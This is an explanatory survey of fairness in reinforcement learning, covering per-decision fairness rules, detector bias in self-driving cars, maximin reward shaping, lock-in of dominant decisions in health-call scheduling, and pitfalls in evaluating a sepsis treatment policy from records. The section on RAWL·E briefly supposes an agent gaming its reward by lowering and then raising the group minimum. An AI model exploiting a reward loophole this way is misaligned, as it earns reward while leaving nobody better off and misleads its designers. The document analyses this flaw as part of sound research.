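The three criteria judge whole runs. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, instead proposed a rule for every single decision, including those during learning, since a job applicant whom a half-trained system turns away has still lost a job. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let L(s, a) be the probability that the learning system chooses a. The rule is

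$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\;\Rightarrow\;L(s,a)\ge L(s,a')$$

In the hiring example, a firm may favour one group of applicants over another only if hiring from the favoured group has more long-term value to the firm. The rule does not account for how that value is shared. For a single choice between policies A and B, it would let the system choose A every time and forbid it to favour B. It also allows a system to pick the same slightly better candidate every time, a problem the next section covers.

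The rule also makes learning very slow, because the system must choose at random until it has evidence that one action is better. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which one action moves forward, the other returns to the start, and only the last state can give a higher reward. If reaching the end takes 20 forward moves in a row, random choices need about 2.1 million steps on average, while a system free to keep moving forward needs 20. Under a looser rule, which forbids only favouring a much worse action, learning time no longer grows exponentially with the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

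Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a rule could guarantee fairness over time without a large loss of performance. Small gaps between groups at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose a course of treatment involves ten decisions that must all go well. If each goes well 99% of the time for one group and 97% for another, the whole course succeeds for about 90% of the first group and 74% of the second.

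Equal rates in every period can also produce unequal rates overall. Suppose a hospital robot fulfils 50% of requests by day and 10% at night, whichever ward they come from. The first ward makes 90 of its 100 requests by day, and the second makes only 10 of its 100 by day. The robot fulfils 46 requests from the first ward and 14 from the second. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) found a related problem with shields, components that block or replace actions. His counterexample shows that a shield can keep decisions fair within each period but not across periods.

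Decisions can also change people's later prospects, so a rule that looks generous may do harm. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of bank lending, without reinforcement learning, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. It assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Lending to someone whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds would therefore lower their score on average.

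In one simulation, a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan. Requiring equal lending rates for black and white applicants led the bank to lend to black applicants who were likely to default, and the black group's average score fell. The score did not fall when the bank maximised profit, or when the rule equalised approval rates among people who would repay. When a default cost ten times the profit from a repaid loan, none of the rules lowered the score.

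The model covers only one round and assumes that refusing a loan leaves a person's score unchanged. Even so, the result is a warning for medicine, where giving a risky treatment to two groups at equal rates could harm the group with fewer patients who would benefit. An assessor should compare both how often each group is selected and what happens to it afterward.

### Evidence from cars and robots

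Much of the evidence about unequal treatment by self-driving cars concerns the perception system that feeds the policy. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, which find people in camera images, on four sets of street scenes. On average, the detectors missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults. The gap was 1.19 points between women and men, and 0.44 points between people with dark and light skin. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that all 24 leading detectors it tested missed children more often than adults, with no significant difference by gender.

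The evidence on skin tone is thinner than that on age, with 3,513 labels from a single dataset compared with 20,115 age labels across all four. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes Li and colleagues as finding that detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin, but an average gap of 0.44 points gives little support for that. A small average gap can also hide a larger one in particular conditions. For example, the overall difference by gender was small, but at night the detectors missed women significantly more often than men.

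Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so their results leave out many of the hardest cases. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares the performance of eight detectors across poses and levels of obstruction, and checks whether the gaps persist between people of similar size in the image. Size could explain part of the age gap, since children take up fewer pixels. Because the 2025 study compares poses and obstruction, it doesn't confirm or overturn the earlier figures for age and skin tone.

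These detectors were not trained with reinforcement learning, but their errors affect any policy that relies on them. Suppose a detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children in a single image. A car takes many images as it approaches, and if the errors were independent, it would miss an adult in five images in a row 0.001% of the time and a child 0.24% of the time. Both risks are much smaller than with one image, but the child's is now 243 times the adult's instead of three times. In practice, a person who is hard to detect in one image is usually hard to detect in the next, so repeated images reduce the risk less than in this example.

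A simulator that gives the policy everyone's exact position has no detection errors, so training in it can't teach the policy to be more careful where children are likely to be. The assessor should test the trained policy with the real detector's error rates for each group.

Bias can also arise in driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language models, including some that take images, on whether to give way to pedestrians. Human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias in this decision, and the paper reports that the models can inherit it. The study does not test policies trained by reinforcement learning, but a policy that starts by imitating human drivers could inherit the same bias.

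A car also distributes risk by choosing where to drive within its lane. Suppose it is passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry. On one path, the risk of serious injury is 4 in a million for the cyclist and 1 in a million for the car's passenger. On another, each faces a risk of 3 in a million. The first path has the lower total risk, but the second has the lower risk for the worst-off person.

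Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planner in 2023 that weighs both of these aims, along with equal treatment, responsibility for the danger and a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The planner compares possible paths using a hand-designed cost function, without reinforcement learning. The tests are therefore evidence that engineers can write a distribution of risk into a planner, but they don't establish whether a policy trained on a similar cost function would produce that distribution.

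Stereotypes can affect a robot's choices too. In a 2022 study by Hundt and colleagues, a simulated robot arm followed commands to pick up blocks printed with photographs of faces, including a command to pack the "criminal" block in a box. The robot should have done nothing, since nothing in a photograph shows that someone is a criminal, but it picked blocks in patterns that matched racial and gender stereotypes. It had learned from demonstrations and relied on a model that matches images with text, so reinforcement learning did not cause the fault. Further training could make the fault worse if the reward counted any completed command as a success and any refusal as a failure.

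Reuel and Ma describe a measure for assistive robots that compares how a robot treats people inside and outside a group. It averages the gaps between the two on four points: whether the robot responds, whom it serves first, whether it keeps a comfortable distance, and whether it keeps a safe one. An assessor should look at each gap separately. If a robot comes dangerously close to wheelchair users 20 percentage points more often than to others but otherwise treats both groups the same, the average gap is only 5 percentage points.

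### RAWL·E and the worst-off agent

RAWL·E applies maximin directly in reinforcement learning. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, tested it on simulated agents that gather berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to each other. Before and after each of its actions, each agent finds the lowest well-being in the group, based on health and berries carried. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if that minimum rose and subtracts 0.4 if it fell.

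In the main test, four agents had plots with different numbers of berries. Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes and compared RAWL·E agents with agents that had no maximin term. Both kinds earned a reward for throwing berries. The RAWL·E agents had a higher minimum well-being (10.82, compared with 7.18) and a higher total (59.8, compared with 51.5). Their Gini index of well-being, which is 0 when everyone is equal, was 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the other agents.

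The gains in food were less certain. The agent that ate least had 4.50 berries instead of 3.79, and the group ate 20.60 instead of 18.94, but neither difference was statistically significant. Episodes lasted slightly longer, 48.19 steps instead of 47.36, which the paper classes as a negligible effect.

RAWL·E agents also received a smaller reward for finding or eating a berry, 0.8 instead of 1.0. Woodgate and colleagues chose the lower figure to offset the extra reward for helping the worst off. They don't report how the best-off agent fared, so it is unclear whether any agent ended up worse off.

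The extra reward has a possible loophole, because it depends on whether the minimum rises or falls but not on how much. An agent could lower the minimum by three units in one step, losing 0.4, and then raise it by one unit in each of the next three steps, gaining 1.2, for a net gain of 0.8 with nobody better off. The results give no sign that this happened. Rewarding the size of the change would close the loophole when there is no discounting, because the rises and falls would cancel out.

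Before adopting the method, a builder would also have to decide when the penalty applies. The paper's formula penalises any fall in the minimum, but in its description of the experiment, an agent is penalised only if it could have raised the minimum and didn't. The agents can also observe everyone's well-being exactly. A car could only estimate the well-being of the people around it, and its estimates could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

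### Whether equality lowers the total

The main objection to equality requirements is that they can leave people worse off overall. Policy D is an extreme case because it closes the gap by harming everyone. A follow-up experiment provides a milder example. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) trained groups of berry-gathering agents on different principles, in a setting where some agents could collect more berries than others. The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes.

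| Principle added to the agent's own reward | Gini index | Fewest berries | Most berries | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 69.12 |
| Highest total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 79.51 |
| Equal shares | 0.38 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 65.82 |
| All three combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 78.64 |

Training for equal shares did the most for the worst-off agent, which got 57% more berries than when the agents followed only their own reward. The total was 5% lower.

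Helping the worst off may not reduce overall performance. In the berry experiment, agents trained on maximin collected the highest total, beating even those trained to maximise it. Li and colleagues also found conditions, such as brighter images, in which detectors were both fairer and more accurate. But the berry results are preliminary and come from a toy world. They are also weak evidence that maximin helps the worst off, because it barely raised the minimum, from 2.06 to 2.09.

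A second reply disputes how the total is measured. An extra point may be worth more to someone whose chances are poor. Reuel and Ma describe a standard way to express this, which replaces each outcome x with

$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

or with log x when α is 1. At α = 0 this is the ordinary total, and higher values give more weight to people who are doing badly. B overtakes A when α is above about 0.3, so even someone who cares only about total welfare could prefer B.

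Designers can also limit the cost in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest helping the disadvantaged group as much as possible without giving up more than a set amount of profit. Adapted to the two-group example, the rule is

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{minority}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge 0.770-\delta$$

where 0.770 is the best available average and δ is the largest acceptable loss. With δ at 0.01, the rule selects B, which costs 0.001, and excludes C, which costs 0.17. With δ at 0.2, it selects C. Whoever sets δ is therefore deciding how many good outcomes the majority may lose for the minority's benefit, and should justify the figure before anyone trains the policy.

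## Detecting when one decision dominates

Jabbari and colleagues proposed a hiring rule that lets a firm pick the same slightly better candidate every time, which is a mild form of decision dominance. Dominance can have several causes, which need different fixes.

### How one choice takes over

Many policies estimate a value for each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two treatments have estimated values of 0.701 and 0.700, and either estimate could be wrong by 0.05. The policy gives every patient the first treatment, although the data can't show which is better. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) says that when help is scarce, always picking the options with the greatest benefit often means that only a small set ever gets picked. Reuel and Ma describe an alternative called calibrated fairness, which selects each option with the probability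 that it is the best one. In this example, it would split patients nearly evenly between the two treatments. If the estimates were 0.90 and 0.70, it would give almost everyone the first treatment.

A single reward term can also outweigh the rest, sometimes only because of the units chosen. Suppose a care robot gains 1 point for each drink it serves and loses 1 point for each millilitre it spills. If it spills 2 ml per drink on average, serving a drink earns −1 and standing still earns 0, so the robot learns not to serve drinks. If the penalty were 1 point per centilitre instead, serving the same drink would earn 0.8, and the robot would learn to serve them.

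The third mechanism is that learning stops too early. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 70%. A system tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher observed success rate. The better treatment fails its trial with probability 0.3, and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.15. In that case, the better treatment has an observed success rate of zero. The worse one has already succeeded once, so its rate can never fall to zero, and the system never tries the better treatment again.

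The full risk is about 21% rather than 15%, because the system can also lock in the worse treatment after both fail at first. Both fail with probability 0.15, and if the system breaks ties at random, the worse one is then the first to succeed in 5 cases out of 12. Each locked-in programme loses about 200 successes per 1,000 patients. Its own records don't reveal this loss, because they show one treatment that works half the time and another that has never worked.

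Post-training a driving policy carries a similar risk when the policy learns only from differences within a group of attempts. If the policy gives way at a crossing in 2% of its attempts, 85% of groups of eight will contain no example of giving way. If it gives way in 0.5% of attempts, 96% of groups will contain none. As the action becomes rarer, training has fewer chances to reinforce it, even when it would have scored better.

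Finally, a policy's past decisions determine which data it gets next. A clinic that never offers a treatment to older patients collects no evidence about how they respond to it, so the data give no basis for the next version of the policy to offer it either. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) describes how patients who get no help can also deteriorate until help would make little difference, which makes the system more likely to pass them over again.

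### When no weights select the compromise

One decision can also dominate because of the form of the objective, even with perfect data and unlimited exploration. Suppose a hospital robot serves two wards at opposite ends of a building. In one shift it can make 10 deliveries to ward A, 10 to ward B, or only 4 to each, because travelling between the wards takes time. The options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

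The usual approach is a weighted sum, with weight w on ward A and 1 − w on ward B:

$$10w,\qquad 10(1-w),\qquad 4w+4(1-w)=4$$

At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the robot choose the compromise. Adjusting the weights can only switch it from one ward to the other. If the robot could manage 6 deliveries to each ward, it would choose the compromise for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The failure therefore depends on which options are available, and a designer can check for it by listing a few of them.

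Tossing a coin before each shift gives each ward an average of 5 deliveries, which is better than 4. But on every actual shift, one ward gets nothing. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, set out two ways of scoring that differ on exactly this point. Let u be a function that turns the two totals into one score, here the smaller of the two, which is the maximin idea applied to wards:

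$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{totals}]\big)=\min(5,5)=5,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{totals})\big]=\tfrac12\min(10,0)+\tfrac12\min(0,10)=0$$

The compromise scores 4 either way. The coin toss therefore ranks higher if you score the average, but the compromise ranks higher if you average the scores. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always give the same result.

The right calculation depends on how long the people affected can wait. A ward can manage with a large delivery of clean linen every second day, so the average matters there, but its supply of urgent medicines has to be adequate on every shift. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery firm with two large clients. A policy that serves one client per run might be fair over many runs, but a client that receives nothing in one run could end its contract.

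The compromise can score highest under a non-linear objective, such as the smaller of the two wards' totals or the sum of their square roots. The sum of square roots is 4 for the compromise and about 3.2 for either extreme. Training with such an objective is harder because the value of the next delivery depends on how many each ward has already had, so the policy's state must include the running totals. Without them, the policy may make the same choice every time it returns to the depot, however long the other ward has waited.

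### Who gets a call from a health worker

SAHELI is a deployed system that has to concentrate help on a few people. It schedules phone calls for ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and a call from a health worker can bring them back, but the health workers can call only a small share of them. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that the system has operated since April 2022 and benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

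The model is a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm" that is in one of two states each week, listening or not listening. She counts as listening if she stays on at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The arms are restless because women can change state whether or not anyone calls them. The reward is 1 for each woman who is listening, and the health workers can make only K calls a week. SAHELI estimates from past records how likely each woman is to change state with and without a call, then uses those estimates to plan the calls.

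Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once is too hard to compute, so the system ranks them by a number called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest extra reward for leaving her alone this week that would make the planner score that choice as highly as calling her. The K women with the highest indices get the calls.

A formula for a simple case shows whom the ranking favours. Take a woman who isn't listening, and assume that a call would help her at least as much now as it would after she had resumed. Let b be her chance of listening next week without a call, a her chance with one, and s her chance of continuing to listen, without a call, once she has started. With discount factor γ, the index is

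$$W=\frac{\gamma\,(a-b)}{1-\gamma\,(s-b)}$$

The numerator is the immediate effect of the call, and the denominator scales it up if that effect would last. The table uses invented numbers and a γ of 0.9.

| Woman | Without a call (b) | With a call (a) | Keeps listening (s) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1.29 |
| Returns by herself | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.12 |
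| Hard to reach | 2% | 7% | 50% | 0.08 |

The health workers call the first woman. The other two have low indices for opposite reasons, since one hardly needs a call and a call wouldn't be enough to help the other much. If enough women resemble the first, the other two may never get a call. In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) also conclude that under rankings of this kind, people are likely to miss out if they would benefit from help but less than others would.

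*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) shows this concentration in a 2021 field trial that divided 23,003 women into three groups. One group received no extra calls, one received them in order of enrolment, and one received them by Whittle index. The researchers had sorted the women into 40 clusters by likely behaviour. In the first week, every call made by index went to women in just four clusters, none of whom were listening, while the calls made by enrolment order reached 20 clusters.

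After seven weeks, the index group, where calls were concentrated, had 32% fewer lapses in listening than the group without extra calls (p = 0.044). Calling in order of enrolment reduced lapses by only 5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). This is a serious argument for letting one decision dominate, because spreading the calls evenly may have helped hardly anyone.

Only about 20% of the women in either called group got a call during the trial, so a large uncalled majority does not by itself show that one decision dominates. Over a longer period, at 225 calls a week for 7,668 women, calling in order of enrolment would reach everyone in about 34 weeks, well within a programme that continues for a year after birth, while calling by index could leave some women uncalled indefinitely.

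The trial also had the feedback problem. Some clusters had no past calls, so Mate and colleagues had to estimate the effect of a call with a rule of thumb. If that rule underestimates the benefit, the index will be too low and may never lead to the call that would correct it.

Later results measure the benefit to the women whom the system selects. Verma and colleagues compared selected women who received calls with a control group of similar selected women who did not. Among 1,554 women who completed interviews, the called group had higher average scores for still taking calcium after the birth (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041) and for still taking iron (0.283 against 0.234, p = 0.098), though the iron result does not meet the usual 0.05 standard. The comparison leaves out women whom the algorithm did not pick, and the five-year account has no analysis of who never received a call.

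That gap matters more with decision-focused learning, a newer method that trains the prediction model to produce better call lists, even if some of its predictions become less accurate. In a trial with 9,000 women, it cut lapses by 31%, compared with 10% for ordinary training. But the training doesn't penalize a wrong prediction about a woman near the bottom of the list unless correcting it would move her into the top K. The model's estimates could therefore be least reliable for the women who aren't called, and an assessor shouldn't accept them as proof that calling those women would be a waste.

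### What a guaranteed minimum costs

The most direct remedy is to guarantee everyone a minimum share of interventions. In a simulation by Li and Varakantham, 100 people shared 10 interventions per step for 1,000 steps. When the system only followed its index ranking, about half of them never got one, while 30% got more than 50 each. The remedy limits how long anyone can go without an intervention. When someone is about to exceed that limit, the system gives them the place of the lowest-ranked person chosen for that step.

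The guarantee reduces the benefit more when it uses more of the capacity. A limit of 50 steps allows 500 interventions, of which the guarantee needs 100, while a limit of 15 steps allows only 150 and the guarantee still needs 100. Li and Varakantham found that their methods still outperformed the simpler ones at limits of 30 steps or more, but that a limit of 15 reduced the benefit substantially.

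Herlihy and colleagues instead set a minimum probability that each person receives help at each step. They simulated 100 people with 20 interventions per step for 180 steps, an average of 36 per person. In the table, benefit is the improvement over no intervention, and unevenness is the distance from an equal distribution. Both are scaled so that the index alone is 100%.

| Rule | Least help a person can expect | Benefit | Unevenness |
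|---|---|---|---|
| Index alone | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Index with a non-linear reward | 0 | 85.1% | 95.8% |
| Minimum probability of 5.6% | 10 on average | 88.7% | 81.8% |
| At least once every 18 steps | 10 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| Minimum probability of 10% | 18 on average | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| At least once every 10 steps | 18 | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| Everyone in turn | 36 | 57.0% | 0% |

Reserving half of all the help for an equal minimum, as the 10% rule does, reduces the benefit by about a fifth. The non-linear reward, which heavily penalises leaving anyone in a bad state, did worse than the 5.6% minimum on both measures. A designer who wants everyone to receive some help should require it directly, because the non-linear reward that solved the two-ward problem doesn't guarantee it here.

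A minimum probability also protects people less than it seems to when help is very scarce. In the ARMMAN trial, a minimum of 1% a week would have used about 77 of the 225 weekly calls, yet a woman held at that minimum for 40 weeks would still have had a 67% chance of never getting a call. A maximum wait avoids this, and in the simulation it also kept slightly more of the benefit.

These simulations assume the planner knows how each person responds. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2023) drops that assumption and proves that its algorithm's total shortfall from the guaranteed minimum grows more slowly than time. The average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero, but people who enter early may get less than their share while the system is still learning.

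Researchers also disagree about whether to guarantee help or results. Herlihy and colleagues chose help, because the planner controls who gets it and because equalising results among very different people could greatly reduce the total benefit. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) aims for equal outcomes instead. For the hard-to-reach woman in the example, a guaranteed call raises her chance of listening by only five percentage points. She may need an action that the system doesn't have, such as a home visit. However the calls are shared out, someone has to check who stays at the bottom of the list to discover this.

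### Tests for dominance

How often a system takes each action overall is a poor test of whether one decision dominates. Suppose two cars each approach 1,000 crossings, with a person waiting at 100 of them, and both cars drive on 90% of the time. The first stops at exactly the 100 crossings where someone is waiting, while the second stops at random and so drives past about 90 of the 100 people. Telling the cars apart requires counting their stops separately for crossings with and without someone waiting.

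Policy entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are in a given state:

$$H(s)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log_2\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of a policy in a given state is 1 bit for an even choice between two actions and 0 when the policy always chooses the same one. In the crossing example, the good car has an entropy of 0 in every state and the dangerous one has 0.47, so high entropy does not prove good judgement. Entropy is more useful during training, when a sharp fall before the policy has tried the alternatives is a warning of lock-in. Engineers can slow the fall by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, but the bonus encourages every alternative, including the dangerous ones, so it should be used only in a simulator.

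An assessor can combine several checks, most of which need only logs and a simulator:

1. Count each action in each type of situation, and separately for each group of people. For a system like SAHELI, this means the share of women who have had a call after six months, by income, language and phone ownership. The prediction model uses these same details, so they can affect who gets a call.
2. List the actions and people that the policy never chose. For each one, ask an expert for a situation in which that choice would be right, then run the policy in it.
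3. Train the policy again several times from different random starting points. If the favourite action changes from one run to the next, chance probably selected it. In the two-treatment example, at least a fifth of the runs would settle on the worse treatment.
4. Cut each reward term in turn to a tenth of its size, retrain the policy and see whether the favourite action changes. For the care robot, this would show that everything depends on the spill penalty.
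5. Compare the gap between the best and second-best action with the uncertainty in their values.

For a quick check across groups, Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a single number for how much the make-up of the selected women differs from that of the whole population. It can reveal a difference, but the assessor still needs each group's share to see which groups are underrepresented.

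Sometimes one decision should dominate, and it will pass all these tests. A car should brake every time a child runs into the road, and a hospital should nearly always use the one antibiotic that works against an infection. In such cases the gap between that decision and the alternatives is large and remains after retraining, and experts can't name a situation the system neglects. When calls are scarce, the test also depends on what the reward counts. SAHELI's reward counts a week of listening equally for every woman, but a missed message may matter far more in a high-risk pregnancy, so the ranking that most increases listening may not be the best one for the women's health.

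### Exploring on people

Most fixes for lock-in require the system to try options that currently look worse. Suppose the programme in the two-treatment example gives the less favoured treatment to 5% of its patients. If that treatment really is worse, about 10 successes are lost per 1,000 patients. Lock-in loses 200 per 1,000 and happens at least 15% of the time, so the average loss is at least 30. Exploration therefore produces more successes overall, even allowing for the patients who get the worse treatment before the records correct the mistake. But some patients get a worse treatment so that others can benefit from what the system learns.

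Medical research ethics usually permits random assignment only while experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. After about 100 patients on each treatment, a difference between 50% and 70% would be fairly clear, and continuing to assign the worse one would be hard to justify. A permanent minimum probability for each option is suitable for reminders and phone calls but much less so for drugs. Deschamps and colleagues also warn that random policies can be ethically questionable or impossible in medical treatment. Before exploration begins, a builder should set the rule for ending it. The builder should also limit exploration to options that a clinician would accept for the individual patient.

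Random selection is easier to justify when there are too few calls for everyone. In the ARMMAN trial, women had consented to the messages and calls, every group kept receiving the health information, and any woman could still request a call. Most women would not have received an extra call under any scheme, so choosing some recipients at random would not have deprived anyone of a call she was entitled to.

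Exploration can burden some groups more than others. Algorithms that prioritize uncertain options will experiment most on the groups with the fewest records. Those groups have the most to gain from better data, but they also face the most trials that turn out badly. The group counts in the first test should therefore list exploratory choices separately.

Trying the neglected actions on public roads would put pedestrians and other drivers at risk without their consent, so designers have to try them in a simulator.

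## Learning treatment decisions from patient records

Engineers can test a rarely used driving action in a simulator, but no simulator reliably predicts how a critically ill patient will respond to a different dose. Researchers therefore mostly learn treatment decisions from hospital records, using offline reinforcement learning. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, a condition in which an infection causes organs to fail. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it to choose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Doctors differ widely in how they balance the two, so a learned policy might have improved on ordinary practice.

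### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, the researchers extracted 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps over a period of up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. They left out patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer aiming for survival.

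A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group became one state. For each of the two treatments, the policy could choose no dose or one of four dose ranges, which makes 25 combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, and there were no intermediate rewards. The discount factor was 0.99.

The researchers then counted how often patients in state s who received treatment a moved to each other state s′. From those counts, the value of a treatment is

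$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where T is the observed proportion of patients who moved to s′, R is any reward on arrival, and V is the value of the best treatment from there. Suppose 100 patients in one state received a low dose, after which 60 moved to a state worth 80 and 40 to a state worth 20. The low dose is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), or about 55. The algorithm picks the highest-valued treatment in every state, recalculates all the values, and repeats until its choices stop changing.

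Choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value favours treatments with few records. Suppose 80% of the patients in a state survive whatever treatment they receive, and ten of the 25 treatments have only five records each. Each of those ten has a 33% chance of showing no deaths, and the chance that at least one of them shows none is 98%. The learned policy would then choose that treatment over a common one with a recorded survival rate of 80%, although it is no better. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

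They trained 500 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of performance on patients held back from training. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. Its policy had an estimated value of 84.5 there, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those it recommended.

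Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the system's choices were on average reliably better than those of human clinicians, but they called for clinical trials. Wighton announced the result for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. No patient had received treatment on the system's advice, so the conclusion depended on how well past records could predict the results of the system's decisions.

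### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under a different one. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula for N patients:

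$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

R_n is the return in patient n's record. The weight w_n compares how likely the recorded treatments were under the new policy with how likely they were under the doctors' practice. If the new policy allows only one treatment in each state, a single recorded treatment that differs from the one allowed makes the weight zero and removes the patient from the calculation.

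Suppose a treatment involves 15 decisions and doctors match the policy half the time at each one. On average, only one record in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, matches the policy at every decision, so 10,000 records contain an average of 0.3 complete matches. About 74% of the time, no record matches and the estimate is 0, however good the policy is. If one record matches, its weight is 32,768 and the estimate is 328 or −328, although a policy's true score must be between −100 and 100.

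The AI Clinician's developers used a weighted version of the method, which divides by the total of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within range, but if only one patient matches, that patient's survival or death decides the whole score. For the evaluation, they also assumed that the policy would choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24. A record with one disagreement therefore still counts, but if doctors use the two treatments equally often, it has only about 1/2,400 of the weight of a full match.

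Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Their learned policy matched the complete records of only 25 of 3,855 test patients on average. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Much of the data is usable only when agreement is very high. In the 15-step example, 90% agreement at each step would leave about 2,060 of the 10,000 records.

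A simple conversion provides another check. Gottesman and colleagues note that if a share m of patients die and treatment lasts T steps, the value of a policy is roughly

$$V\approx100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients in the test data who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate between 1% and 2%. According to the 2018 paper, attempts over the previous 10–15 years to develop new treatments for reducing sepsis deaths had all failed. An error in the estimate is much more likely than a policy that prevents nine deaths in ten merely by adjusting two existing treatments.

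### When sicker patients receive more of the drug

Even with plenty of matching records, confounding can make an estimate wrong. A confounder affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient is. The table shows 1,000 invented patients, half of them very sick. The drug lowers the death rate in both halves, and doctors give it mostly to the very sick.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
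|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sick | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less sick | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

If the records don't show who was very sick, the algorithm treats all 1,000 patients as being in the same state. The treated patients died nearly twice as often as the untreated, so the algorithm learns to withhold the drug from everyone. If doctors followed that policy, 300 of the 1,000 would die, compared with 255 under the old practice and 225 if everyone received the drug.

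Off-policy evaluation would not catch the mistake. Without information on severity, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of going untreated, so each untreated record gets a weight of 2. The 90 deaths among untreated patients then count as 180 out of 1,000, which gives an estimated death rate of 18% for never treating, when the true rate is 30%. If the records show severity, untreated patients get a weight of 5 if they were very sick and 1.25 if they were not. The estimate is then 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 deaths, or the correct 30%. Collecting ten times as many records without severity would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

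Patient records contain many measures of severity, but doctors also act on things they see and don't record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of water lost through the skin and breath, which electronic records miss. Without such information, a system might recommend more fluid for a patient when the doctor at the bedside can easily see that the patient already has too much.

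Grouping patients into states can also discard information in the records. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with that first policy fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend more on an arbitrary data-processing step than on the illness.

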